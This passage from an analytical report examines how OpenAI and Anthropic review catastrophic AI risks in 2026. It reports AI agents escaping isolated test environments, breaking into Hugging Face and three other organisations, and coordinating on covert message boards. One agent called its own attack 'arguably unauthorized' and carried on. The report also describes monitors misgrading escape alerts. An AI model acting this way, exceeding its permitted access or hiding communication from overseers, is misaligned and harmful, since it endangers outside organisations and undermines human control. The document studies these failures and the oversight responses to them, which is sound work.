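In August 2026, OpenAI decided that its approach needed to go beyond the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra. The company promised to revise the framework to combine its safeguards for training and release. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described this as a rewrite of a document that largely dates from 2023.

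In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level first. By the start of December 2026, the promised rewrite did not appear to have come out, so it is not yet possible to say which risks it will track. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October, as reported in CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, but that document describes how models should behave, not which risks the company's reviewers should assess.

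OpenAI has meanwhile changed parts of the process. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which argue that a system is safe and give the evidence. OpenAI treats this as a goal and says it is still writing a framework for the practice.

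Safety cases, which are arguments that a model is safe, could help reviewers give more attention to unmeasured risks. Reviewers can ask what the argument leaves out, such as the possibility that the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests, whereas checking scores against thresholds can miss a risk that has neither. Reviewing a safety case takes more skill and time than comparing two numbers, and a persuasive one can still be wrong.

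By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company "may" review its conclusions with the Safety Advisory Group, with oversight by the Safety and Security Committee. The word "may" leaves open how many of the new reviews the group will see. Seeing all of them would give members a fuller picture but could leave them less time for each.

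Later that month, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that the industry agree on limits that developers could exceed only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, one measure of progress would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. OpenAI considers perplexity the closest thing it has to an IQ score for models.

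Unlike the 2025 framework, a limit based on general ability could trigger a review of every serious risk, including those without a test, because developers would not first have to measure each danger separately. But reviewers can't learn from perplexity which dangers to look for, and two models with the same score could behave very differently. Altman and Brockman suggested that the first limit should prioritize whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, which the 2025 framework left largely to its research categories.

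## OpenAI's Hugging Face incident: warnings that did not reach decision-makers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose platform people use to share AI models and data. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May. The later alarms were handled by incident responders, who deal with security emergencies, rather than by the company's safety review board. The case is therefore much better evidence of how a danger gets onto anyone's agenda than of how a board divides its time in a meeting.

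### From late May to 20 July

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the fullest account of what staff saw. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages. Agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, later used the store as a message board too.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
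|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders of incident response still did not know about the board in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the software store | They took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
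| 7 July | The known weaknesses had fixes | Cyber tests resumed |
| 19 July | The security tool raised another alert | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found evidence linking the agents to the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

The decision on 27 June is easier to understand because staff had asked the agents to hack something. Signs of hacking could therefore have looked like the test working as planned. But the agents had gained control of the software store the day before the decision, and responders did not discover this for another eight days.

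On 5 July, the responders treated the problem as serious. They blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. These repairs addressed how the agents had got in, but not why they kept trying or what they had told one another. Rebuilding the store also wiped the message board as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, agents had found another way onto the internet and started a new board.

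OpenAI admits that the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". Even after Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI did not suspect its own agents. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to check whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in, because the model had already learned some of these behaviors in training. Keeping the tests closed after 5 July would have been more likely to prevent it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

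### A problem that belonged to nobody

OpenAI's explanation is that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety incident and security incident. A security team will naturally look for the vulnerability an intruder used and fix it. A team that studies model behaviour might ask why the model tried to get out, but it may never hear about a compromised software store. An agent that breaks into its developer's systems to finish a test is a problem for both teams, and either could reasonably assume that the other was handling it.

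This partly resembles a hidden profile. One team had seen agents passing notes and reaching the internet, while the responders in July knew how badly the agents had compromised the store. Together, those facts suggested that the agents were cooperating to escape. But participants in hidden-profile experiments all join the same discussion, and there is no sign that the team and the responders ever had such a discussion.

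Information also got lost within incident response, so poor communication between departments can't be the whole explanation either. On 27 June, the security responders linked the alert to the message board, but eight days later the leaders of incident response did not know the board existed.

The difficulty of the subject is a weaker explanation, because OpenAI's responders understood a complicated intrusion well enough to repair it within two days. They seem to have had the expertise to understand the notes between agents but no reason to treat them as important.

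The warnings may have failed to reach decision-makers partly because the test was designed to produce a score. OpenAI found that the agents' attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores, so a report to the Safety Advisory Group could have listed every ExploitGym result correctly without any sign that something had gone wrong. Testers can add observations to the report, but only about behavior that someone has noticed.

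### The records nobody was reading

OpenAI already had software that could make such observations by monitoring a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI had focused this monitoring on its staff's use of coding agents more than on research work such as training and tests, presumably because coding agents handle real company systems, while the research agents were supposed to be sealed off.

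The research agents' written reasoning would have been worth reading, since one agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. OpenAI later reviewed the records of an earlier training run and found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during training. OpenAI already had this evidence, so staff could have measured the risk but failed to look.

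Reading everything would have taken a lot of computing power, but OpenAI could have started with the tasks that agents kept failing. None of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, though this pattern is much easier to see in hindsight. An unsolved task normally adds a zero to the score, so a busy researcher has little reason to check what the agent did while failing.

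### Warnings that did reach executives

Some evidence suggests that some decision-makers at OpenAI knew about the risks and chose to go ahead, although OpenAI's own account suggests that they did not know enough. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that, months before the incident, two employees emailed top executives to warn that staff were not properly monitoring new models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures in response.

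The reporters saw the emails, so this evidence is stronger than an anonymous recollection. The emails concerned monitoring in general and did not report the message board, so they don't contradict OpenAI's claim about what its response leaders knew in July. But they do undermine the idea that better escalation would have been enough. At least one warning reached people with the power to act, and they put the release schedule first, much as BP put its budget ahead of repairs at its Texas City refinery.

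*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, claims that the team in late May decided not to halt the work or pass the information up. That may be right, but OpenAI's published account establishes only that the team saw the activity and that the response leaders later did not know about it. Someone might have reported it to a manager who did nothing, or mentioned it in a message that nobody read. These possibilities call for different remedies. Requiring staff to report such activity helps if the team stayed silent, but not if a manager ignored the report.

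There is no public evidence that anyone told the Safety Advisory Group about the message board, the June alert or the July compromise before 19 July. OpenAI says the group had a role after the incident, when the company's safety governance processes reviewed the investigation and the remedies. OpenAI does not publish what the group receives, so the group may have known more than the public record shows. Employees told Frenkel and colleagues that Greg Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. The two could have dealt with a compromised software store without involving the group.

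Staff also had little formal reason to involve the group. Its main job under the framework was to recommend safeguards for deploying models, and the model behind most of the activity was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents' behaviour came closest to "undermining safeguards", a research category with no threshold that would have required a decision.

### Who can stop a test

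In August, OpenAI said it would add rules to its safety incident plan for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend. The new rules rank incidents by severity and specify what staff must escalate. The planned triggers include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, so both behaviours the team saw in late May would qualify.

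OpenAI also promised to settle who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify affected companies and approve a restart. On 7 July, for instance, someone responsible for approving restarts could have asked, before letting the tests resume, why the agents had attacked the store. The benefit depends on who gets the job, because an executive under pressure to release a model might approve a restart without asking.

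For the most severe alerts, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams at any hour. Under a new rule, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This reverses the burden of proof that applied on 27 June, when the run continued because nobody had established that it needed to stop. Teams will also pause some harmless runs, and researchers who lose work to false alarms may press for the system to send fewer of them.

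OpenAI extended its monitoring to training and tests. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through the new system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If staff had followed the pause rule, the test would have stopped about an hour after the escape.

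The replay is encouraging, but it makes the new system look better than it is, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at recognising that kind of behaviour. The replay also couldn't test whether people would act on the alert, the step that had failed on 27 June.

### What happened on 20 September

A fairer test came less than a month after OpenAI published its new rules. On 20 September, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and asked an outside chatbot questions. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and they stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses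 internet curbs* (2026).

OpenAI had become much better at detecting problems since May, when it relied on somebody happening to notice them, but it had improved much less at deciding to stop a run. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff overran it by about two hours. OpenAI blamed "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The automatic stop may even have made things worse, because a reviewer who sees that it hasn't ended a run might conclude that the run is harmless.

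OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and the monitors had not always rated the alerts as severe as expected. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, explains one reason. When an agent did not get the information it sought, the alert could be misread as a failed escape, even though the agent's requests had already left the isolated environment. This is a serious weakness in escalating alerts by severity, because an alert graded too low may never reach the people who could correct the grade.

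OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. Each research job needs Control Room's permission before the model produces any output, so stopping a job doesn't depend on the job shutting itself down. This should fix the technical part of the delay in September. It would not have helped on 27 June, when staff could have stopped the run but decided not to.

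The Insider's Russian report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* says a monitoring model can also order a stop itself. This could take the hesitant human out of the decision, provided the monitor grades the danger correctly. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published how often it uses Control Room or how many stops are false alarms.

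The company's wider response in September was much more cautious than in early July. The agent had done little visible harm, yet OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models while it checked the repair and looked for other gaps. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's later account, says the pause lasted 11 days. In July, cyber tests had resumed two days after responders found a serious compromise. But by September OpenAI was also under investigation and had far more to lose from another break-in, so the new rules may not fully explain its caution.

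### Safety cases and reviews at each stage

The September run had a safety case, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, and the second held for this agent but not reliably for the others. Because the assumptions were written down, OpenAI could identify which part of its argument had failed and stop other work that relied on it. When responders repaired a flaw in July, they had no such document in which they could check what else depended on the agents staying isolated.

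OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases, published nine days after the incident, rely on training models to behave as intended, containing them and monitoring them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI recommends keeping agents' records where nobody can alter them and pausing a run automatically after a serious alert. It also recommends that developers track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set limits that block further work. Tracking this would give reviewers a number for one of the risks that boards have found hardest to assess, although it could miss models that recognise a test without writing so in their reasoning.

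The guidelines cover training but not the use of finished models. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi thought that fully implementing them would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice, but he did not know whether they would be enough. OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI now also requires a model to pass safety reviews before staff use it and before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet be confident that the model will behave well. As a model gains wider access, the company relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. Reviewers therefore have to ask different questions at each stage and can't rely on an earlier approval.

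These reviews would have done little about the July incident, because they apply when a model leaves the research stage and the prototype was still in it. Safety cases matter more during research. OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for any research job in which a model acts as an agent, so someone must consider the dangers before the work starts. It is unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group sees these cases.

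The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September is better evidence that warnings about a model's behaviour can now stop a release. Zvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, says the model did worse than its predecessor on honesty about its own actions and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. When OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025, the numbers were good and testers had only a vague unease. This time the researchers had poor test results, which are harder to dismiss. Sam Altman described the decision as normal business because users would not have liked the model. Safety and commercial interest therefore both favoured shelving it, which made this an easier test than a dangerous model that customers loved would be.

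### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper oversight (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). He also claims that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has tested these allegations.

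OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the detailed reports and stronger safeguards that followed the incident, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed escapes, which supports OpenAI's point about the rest of the industry but doesn't settle whether OpenAI acted reasonably after its own staff had seen warning signs.

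California also accuses OpenAI of concealing how often it lost control of its agents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state claims that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents but told investigators about more than 80. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks. OpenAI has admitted to at least one undisclosed episode, in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers later found roughly 17,000 of the agents' posts on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI promised rules for disclosing such behaviour.

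The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each entity would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though a court might count them differently. An order to change how the company tests its models, which Bonta is also seeking, would matter much more. He also wants any profits from the practices he calls risky.

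The lawsuit could also produce better evidence about who knew what. OpenAI's report leaves out what the team did after seeing the message board in May, and why the on-call staff let the run continue in June. Emails and incident logs might show both, as well as whether anybody thought of telling the Safety Advisory Group. They would become public only if the state obtained them and used them in open court, and a settlement could leave them sealed.

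## Anthropic: judging whether AI can speed up AI research

OpenAI's framework leaves some serious risks off its tracked list because nobody can measure them well. Anthropic lists one such risk and requires itself to judge whether AI now speeds up AI research so much that new dangers could appear faster than people can prepare for them. This case helps to separate two explanations of uneven scrutiny, because reviewers would work hard on the question if they follow a list but neglect it if they favour what they can measure.

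### Two people make the decision

Anthropic has revised its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk several times. The latest version appears to be *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Under it, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Staff with expertise in each subject assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments.

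The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing or releasing models. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision, the report and the internal comments afterwards. They must approve a report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks other companies' models already pose.

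Two people make the decision, so a silent committee member like Mr Brickworth is less of a worry here than what information they receive. Sending the objections with the report is a sensible precaution. BP's directors saw only a condensed summary, whereas Anthropic's should be able to read what the internal critics wrote. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, to someone other than the officer if they prefer. But the directors usually see the objections only after the decision, when reversing it is more awkward.

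There is some evidence that the internal challenge takes place. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of the February 2026 report, lists an internal review among the documents Anthropic shared. The August report also has a section on Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewing the misalignment assessment. Such a review might catch mistakes, but it is poor evidence of whether people can trust Claude.

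Risk Reports don't accompany every release. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, and the officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy it.

### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 tied capability thresholds to safeguards. Anthropic had to show either that a model was far enough below a threshold or that the safeguards required for models that crossed it were in place.

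In version 3.0, announced on 24 February, Anthropic (2026) separated what it promises to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. It also stopped listing specific safeguards for future models and now says a developer should make a "strong argument" that its systems will not cause a catastrophe. If Anthropic lacks such an argument, it commits to delaying its most capable models only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up.

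Anthropic then revised the policy four times by July. Version 3.2, from 29 April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Anthropic must arrange such a review if it concludes that a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes that threshold as a very high bar.

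### Biological weapons: something to compare with

The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon that could kill on a catastrophic scale. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new type of weapon capable of at least as much damage as COVID-19. For CB-2, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists in the world.

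Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Across all the biology and chemistry evaluations, it differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. It also shared several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in the earlier model. Anthropic released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as two of its other models.

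This also takes some judgement, since someone has to decide which weaknesses disqualify a model. But the reviewers can compare the model with human specialists, whose work they can describe, and with an earlier model that has already been through the same assessment. The weaknesses are also fairly specific. Zvi's *Claude Opus 5* mentions, in discussing an earlier card, that the model wasted effort checking its own work and overcomplicated its solutions.

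Anthropic can also test its biological safeguards against a demanding human standard, but nobody has an equally convenient measure of whether AI is speeding up AI research. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of finding ways around the safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Staff built an automated system and compared it with bounties that ran from April to September 2026. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October, nearly three months early.

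### The tests that models outgrew

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate progress.

At first Anthropic could rely largely on tests. Its November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 covers a set of hard software problems and two collections of AI research tasks. The tasks include forecasting, training a language model, writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run), and reinforcement learning for a four-legged robot. The card then covers a survey of staff who used the model.

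A test like this is useful while models fail it, because a model that can't finish a short research task is unlikely to replace a researcher. A pass is much less informative, because a researcher also has to choose which problems are worth solving and notice when a promising result is wrong. Once several models score near the maximum, the test also can't show which of them is better.

By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to say confidently that a model had not crossed the lower threshold, and said that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But the company did not want to rely only on that judgement, so it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage Anthropic's work, and promised one for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This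 is a good way to handle a doubtful measurement, because Anthropic did some of the work that crossing the threshold would have required without first having to settle whether the model had crossed it.

The tests were no more useful by July, when Claude Opus 5 came out and Zvi complained that the autonomy evaluations were "fully saturated" and that Anthropic was "going on vibes". That is a little unfair, since Anthropic had other evidence. In the summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic gives two main reasons for thinking the model is below the threshold: the model is nowhere near able to replace the company's researchers and engineers, and the company's own measurements show no sign that AI has lastingly doubled the speed of its work. Anthropic adds that external testing was consistent with this.

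### Asking the staff

People who use a model all day know things about it that a test can't capture, such as how often they have to step in when it fails, but their answers are still hard to use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the results of informal polls and interviews that METR used in a study of the company, published in November 2026. Staff who used the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that.

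Yet METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. These numbers measure different things, and the first describes users of the newest model while the second covers a whole year. Waiting could also create a large gap between how productive researchers feel and how fast they finish projects. Suppose a project takes 50 days of work and 50 days of waiting for training runs to finish. If AI makes the work 12 times faster, the project takes about 54 days instead of 100, so the researchers finish it less than twice as fast.

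Staff may also overestimate how much time AI saves them. People who use a tool for everything have difficulty imagining how long a task would have taken without it, and they may use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. The code reviewers whom Fregnan and colleagues tested often misjudged what had affected their own work.

The wording of a survey also matters. The first part of Anthropic's threshold concerns replacing people, so asking staff about their productivity reveals little about whether a model meets it. Somebody can be twelve times as productive with a model that could not replace a single colleague, because it still needs a person to direct it. Asking about replacement is more relevant, but staff would have to predict the result of something nobody has tried. They may also know that certain answers would bring extra safeguards and delays.

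Surveys are still useful, though they are better evidence of a change in the speed-up than of its size. If the same people answer the same question every few months, their exaggeration may stay fairly constant, so a sudden doubling in their estimates would deserve attention.

### Twice as fast as what?

Under version 3.4, Anthropic's models could cross the AI research threshold in two ways. The first is to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of the humans' cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", in which AI abilities improve twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the best extended run it has seen without such help. For the second, it must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the speedup, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster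 progress.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year the computing power used for training triples and better methods triple what each unit of it achieves, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years' progress in one, which requires a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9).

Doubling researchers' productivity probably wouldn't be enough. Even if that doubled the pace at which methods improve, better methods would give a ninefold gain while computing power still tripled. The combined gain would be 27-fold, or a year and a half of normal progress in one year.

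Anthropic measures the pace with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR's figure of 1.9 comes from this index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of two lies inside that range, so the figure doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. Someone also has to decide how much of any speed-up is due to AI rather than to extra staff or computing power.

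Waiting for a sustained acceleration makes the estimate more reliable but delays it, and BP had the same problem with lagging indicators. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, and on 2 November it amended its prospectus, the document that tells investors about a company and its risks. According to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing, the company admitted in the amended prospectus that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it happened.

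Anthropic revised or clarified the threshold in March 2025, April 2026 and July 2026, apart from the general rewrite in February 2026. In the July 2026 change, it decided that the threshold is not crossed if AI speeds up research but something else slows it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace gives little sign of that.

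A risk on the list got repeated attention even after its tests stopped working, which counts against the idea that reviewers neglect whatever they can't measure well. But listing the risk could not improve the evidence, and a company that keeps revising a threshold while approaching it will naturally arouse suspicion.

### Counting the pages

Without minutes or time records, one might try to estimate how much scrutiny each risk gets from how much Anthropic writes about it. The contents list of the Opus 4.5 card shows the page on which each part begins, which allows a rough count of pages.

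| Part of the Opus 4.5 card | Approximate pages |
|---|---|
| Autonomy: introduction | 2 |
| Autonomy: hard software problems | 1 |
| Autonomy: first set of AI research tasks | 6 |
| Autonomy: second set of AI research tasks | 1 |
| Autonomy: staff survey | 1 |
| Cyberattacks | 8 |

Autonomy gets 11 pages and cyberattacks get 8, so by page count Anthropic paid more attention to the question that was harder to answer. But the first set of research tasks takes up six pages mostly because it contains six tasks, each with its own heading, while the survey takes up one page. If Anthropic was already relying on subjective assessments to rule out the threshold, the survey may have mattered more to the decision than those six tasks.

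Page counts can also mislead because a table of automated test results can fill a page with little effort, while a paragraph may summarise weeks of argument. Writers can reuse text from earlier cards. Most importantly, page counts don't show what the two people making the decision read or asked about.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is a more striking example. Its section on misaligned models in high-stakes settings runs from page 17 to at least page 83. The subject is difficult and technical, and includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The section's length makes it hard to argue that Anthropic's specialists avoid hard questions. Yet sandboxing in training and evaluations, which means isolating a model so that it can't affect outside systems, gets about a page at most, though it was the safeguard that had just failed. The contents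 list puts it on page 82 and the next subject on page 83.

### Who was responsible for the test environment?

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the incidents dated back to April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

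The four thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills and publishes the results in system cards, but none of the thresholds covers cyberattacks. The closest is the one for misaligned AI, which concerns sabotage that would make a global catastrophe irreversibly and substantially more likely. Breaking into three organisations falls far short of that.

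Reviewers could still have considered the test environment as a safeguard, as the August report does, but the policy doesn't require anyone to approve the setup of an individual test. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, and running a test is arguably neither. In October 2024, Anthropic also published non-binding plans for an Executive Risk Council to oversee its security programmes. Such a council would be well suited to handle the problem if its members saw a test as a possible source of attacks on other people.

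So somebody was probably responsible for the safety of the environment in general, but no reviewer had to check it before a particular test began. OpenAI had a similar gap when its agents broke into Hugging Face. People at both companies treated tests mainly as a way to learn about danger, and the formal reviews concentrated on what the tests found.

How a company classifies an incident can also determine who investigates it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, about a letter that Anthropic sent to Congress and later walked back. The letter described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The misconfiguration may well explain how the models could reach real systems, but it doesn't explain why they kept attacking. They may have believed that everything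 was part of the exercise. If reviewers are too quick to accept misconfiguration as the explanation, engineers will fix the network without anyone studying the model.

On 31 August, Anthropic announced in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These pauses reduced the immediate danger, but preventing a repeat also depends on who must approve an environment before testing resumes.

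Anthropic also widened its alignment tests, which, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), now include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Impossible tasks are a good addition, because OpenAI's agents had mostly discussed problems that no model had ever solved. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than other recent models to go beyond the limits people set for it. That is useful evidence about the model, but it doesn't show that the next test environment will be secure.

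### Is judgement better than a fixed test?

For practical reasons, Anthropic gave up tests chosen in advance. It explained in 2024 that such tests may miss new risks or give warnings too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Its original three-month schedule had also pushed staff to run evaluations frequently instead of improving them. In one case they finished three days late and, according to Anthropic, got better results because of the delay, so a rule that counts the delay as a failure may well reward meeting deadlines over getting good results.

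Critics reply that judgement leaves outsiders with little to check. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi argues that a policy based on flexibility and a "strong argument" depends on trust, since the company can rewrite the policy at any time. He had already written in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the evaluation process was "breaking down", although he agreed with the decision to release that model. Anthropic concedes part of the point in the policy, noting that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

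Anthropic assesses biological weapons risk by combining judgement with tests that models still partly fail, but for AI research it has to rely mostly on judgement. This is a particular problem because the people judging run a company that benefits from faster research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

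Five days after METR's review, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a new amendment to the prospectus, in which the company based this declaration on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In a system card dated the day before, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the policy counts an acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes.

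This episode is the best argument for holistic judgement, because people looking at the whole trend could raise the alarm earlier, when a fixed test of current models might have found nothing. But it also reveals a weakness in the September card, where Anthropic's summary reported that its measures did not show a sustained doubling but didn't say whether it expected one. Expecting one would have been enough to cross the threshold under the policy in force since July. Either Anthropic's expectations changed considerably in seven weeks, or the summary covered only half of the threshold.

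The prospectus is an imperfect source on whether AI can speed up AI research. Companies have a legal reason to warn investors about every serious risk, and a company selling shares may also benefit from suggesting that its technology is about to improve itself. Ghosts in the Machine repeats TechCrunch's caution that such a document is both disclosure and marketing.

On 30 November, Anthropic went beyond a warning and paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Meeting the threshold does not automatically require a pause. Under the same policy, Anthropic could have carried on unless it had clear evidence that it was well ahead or strong evidence that its closest rivals had better protection.

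## Microsoft and Meta: deciding which products get a full review

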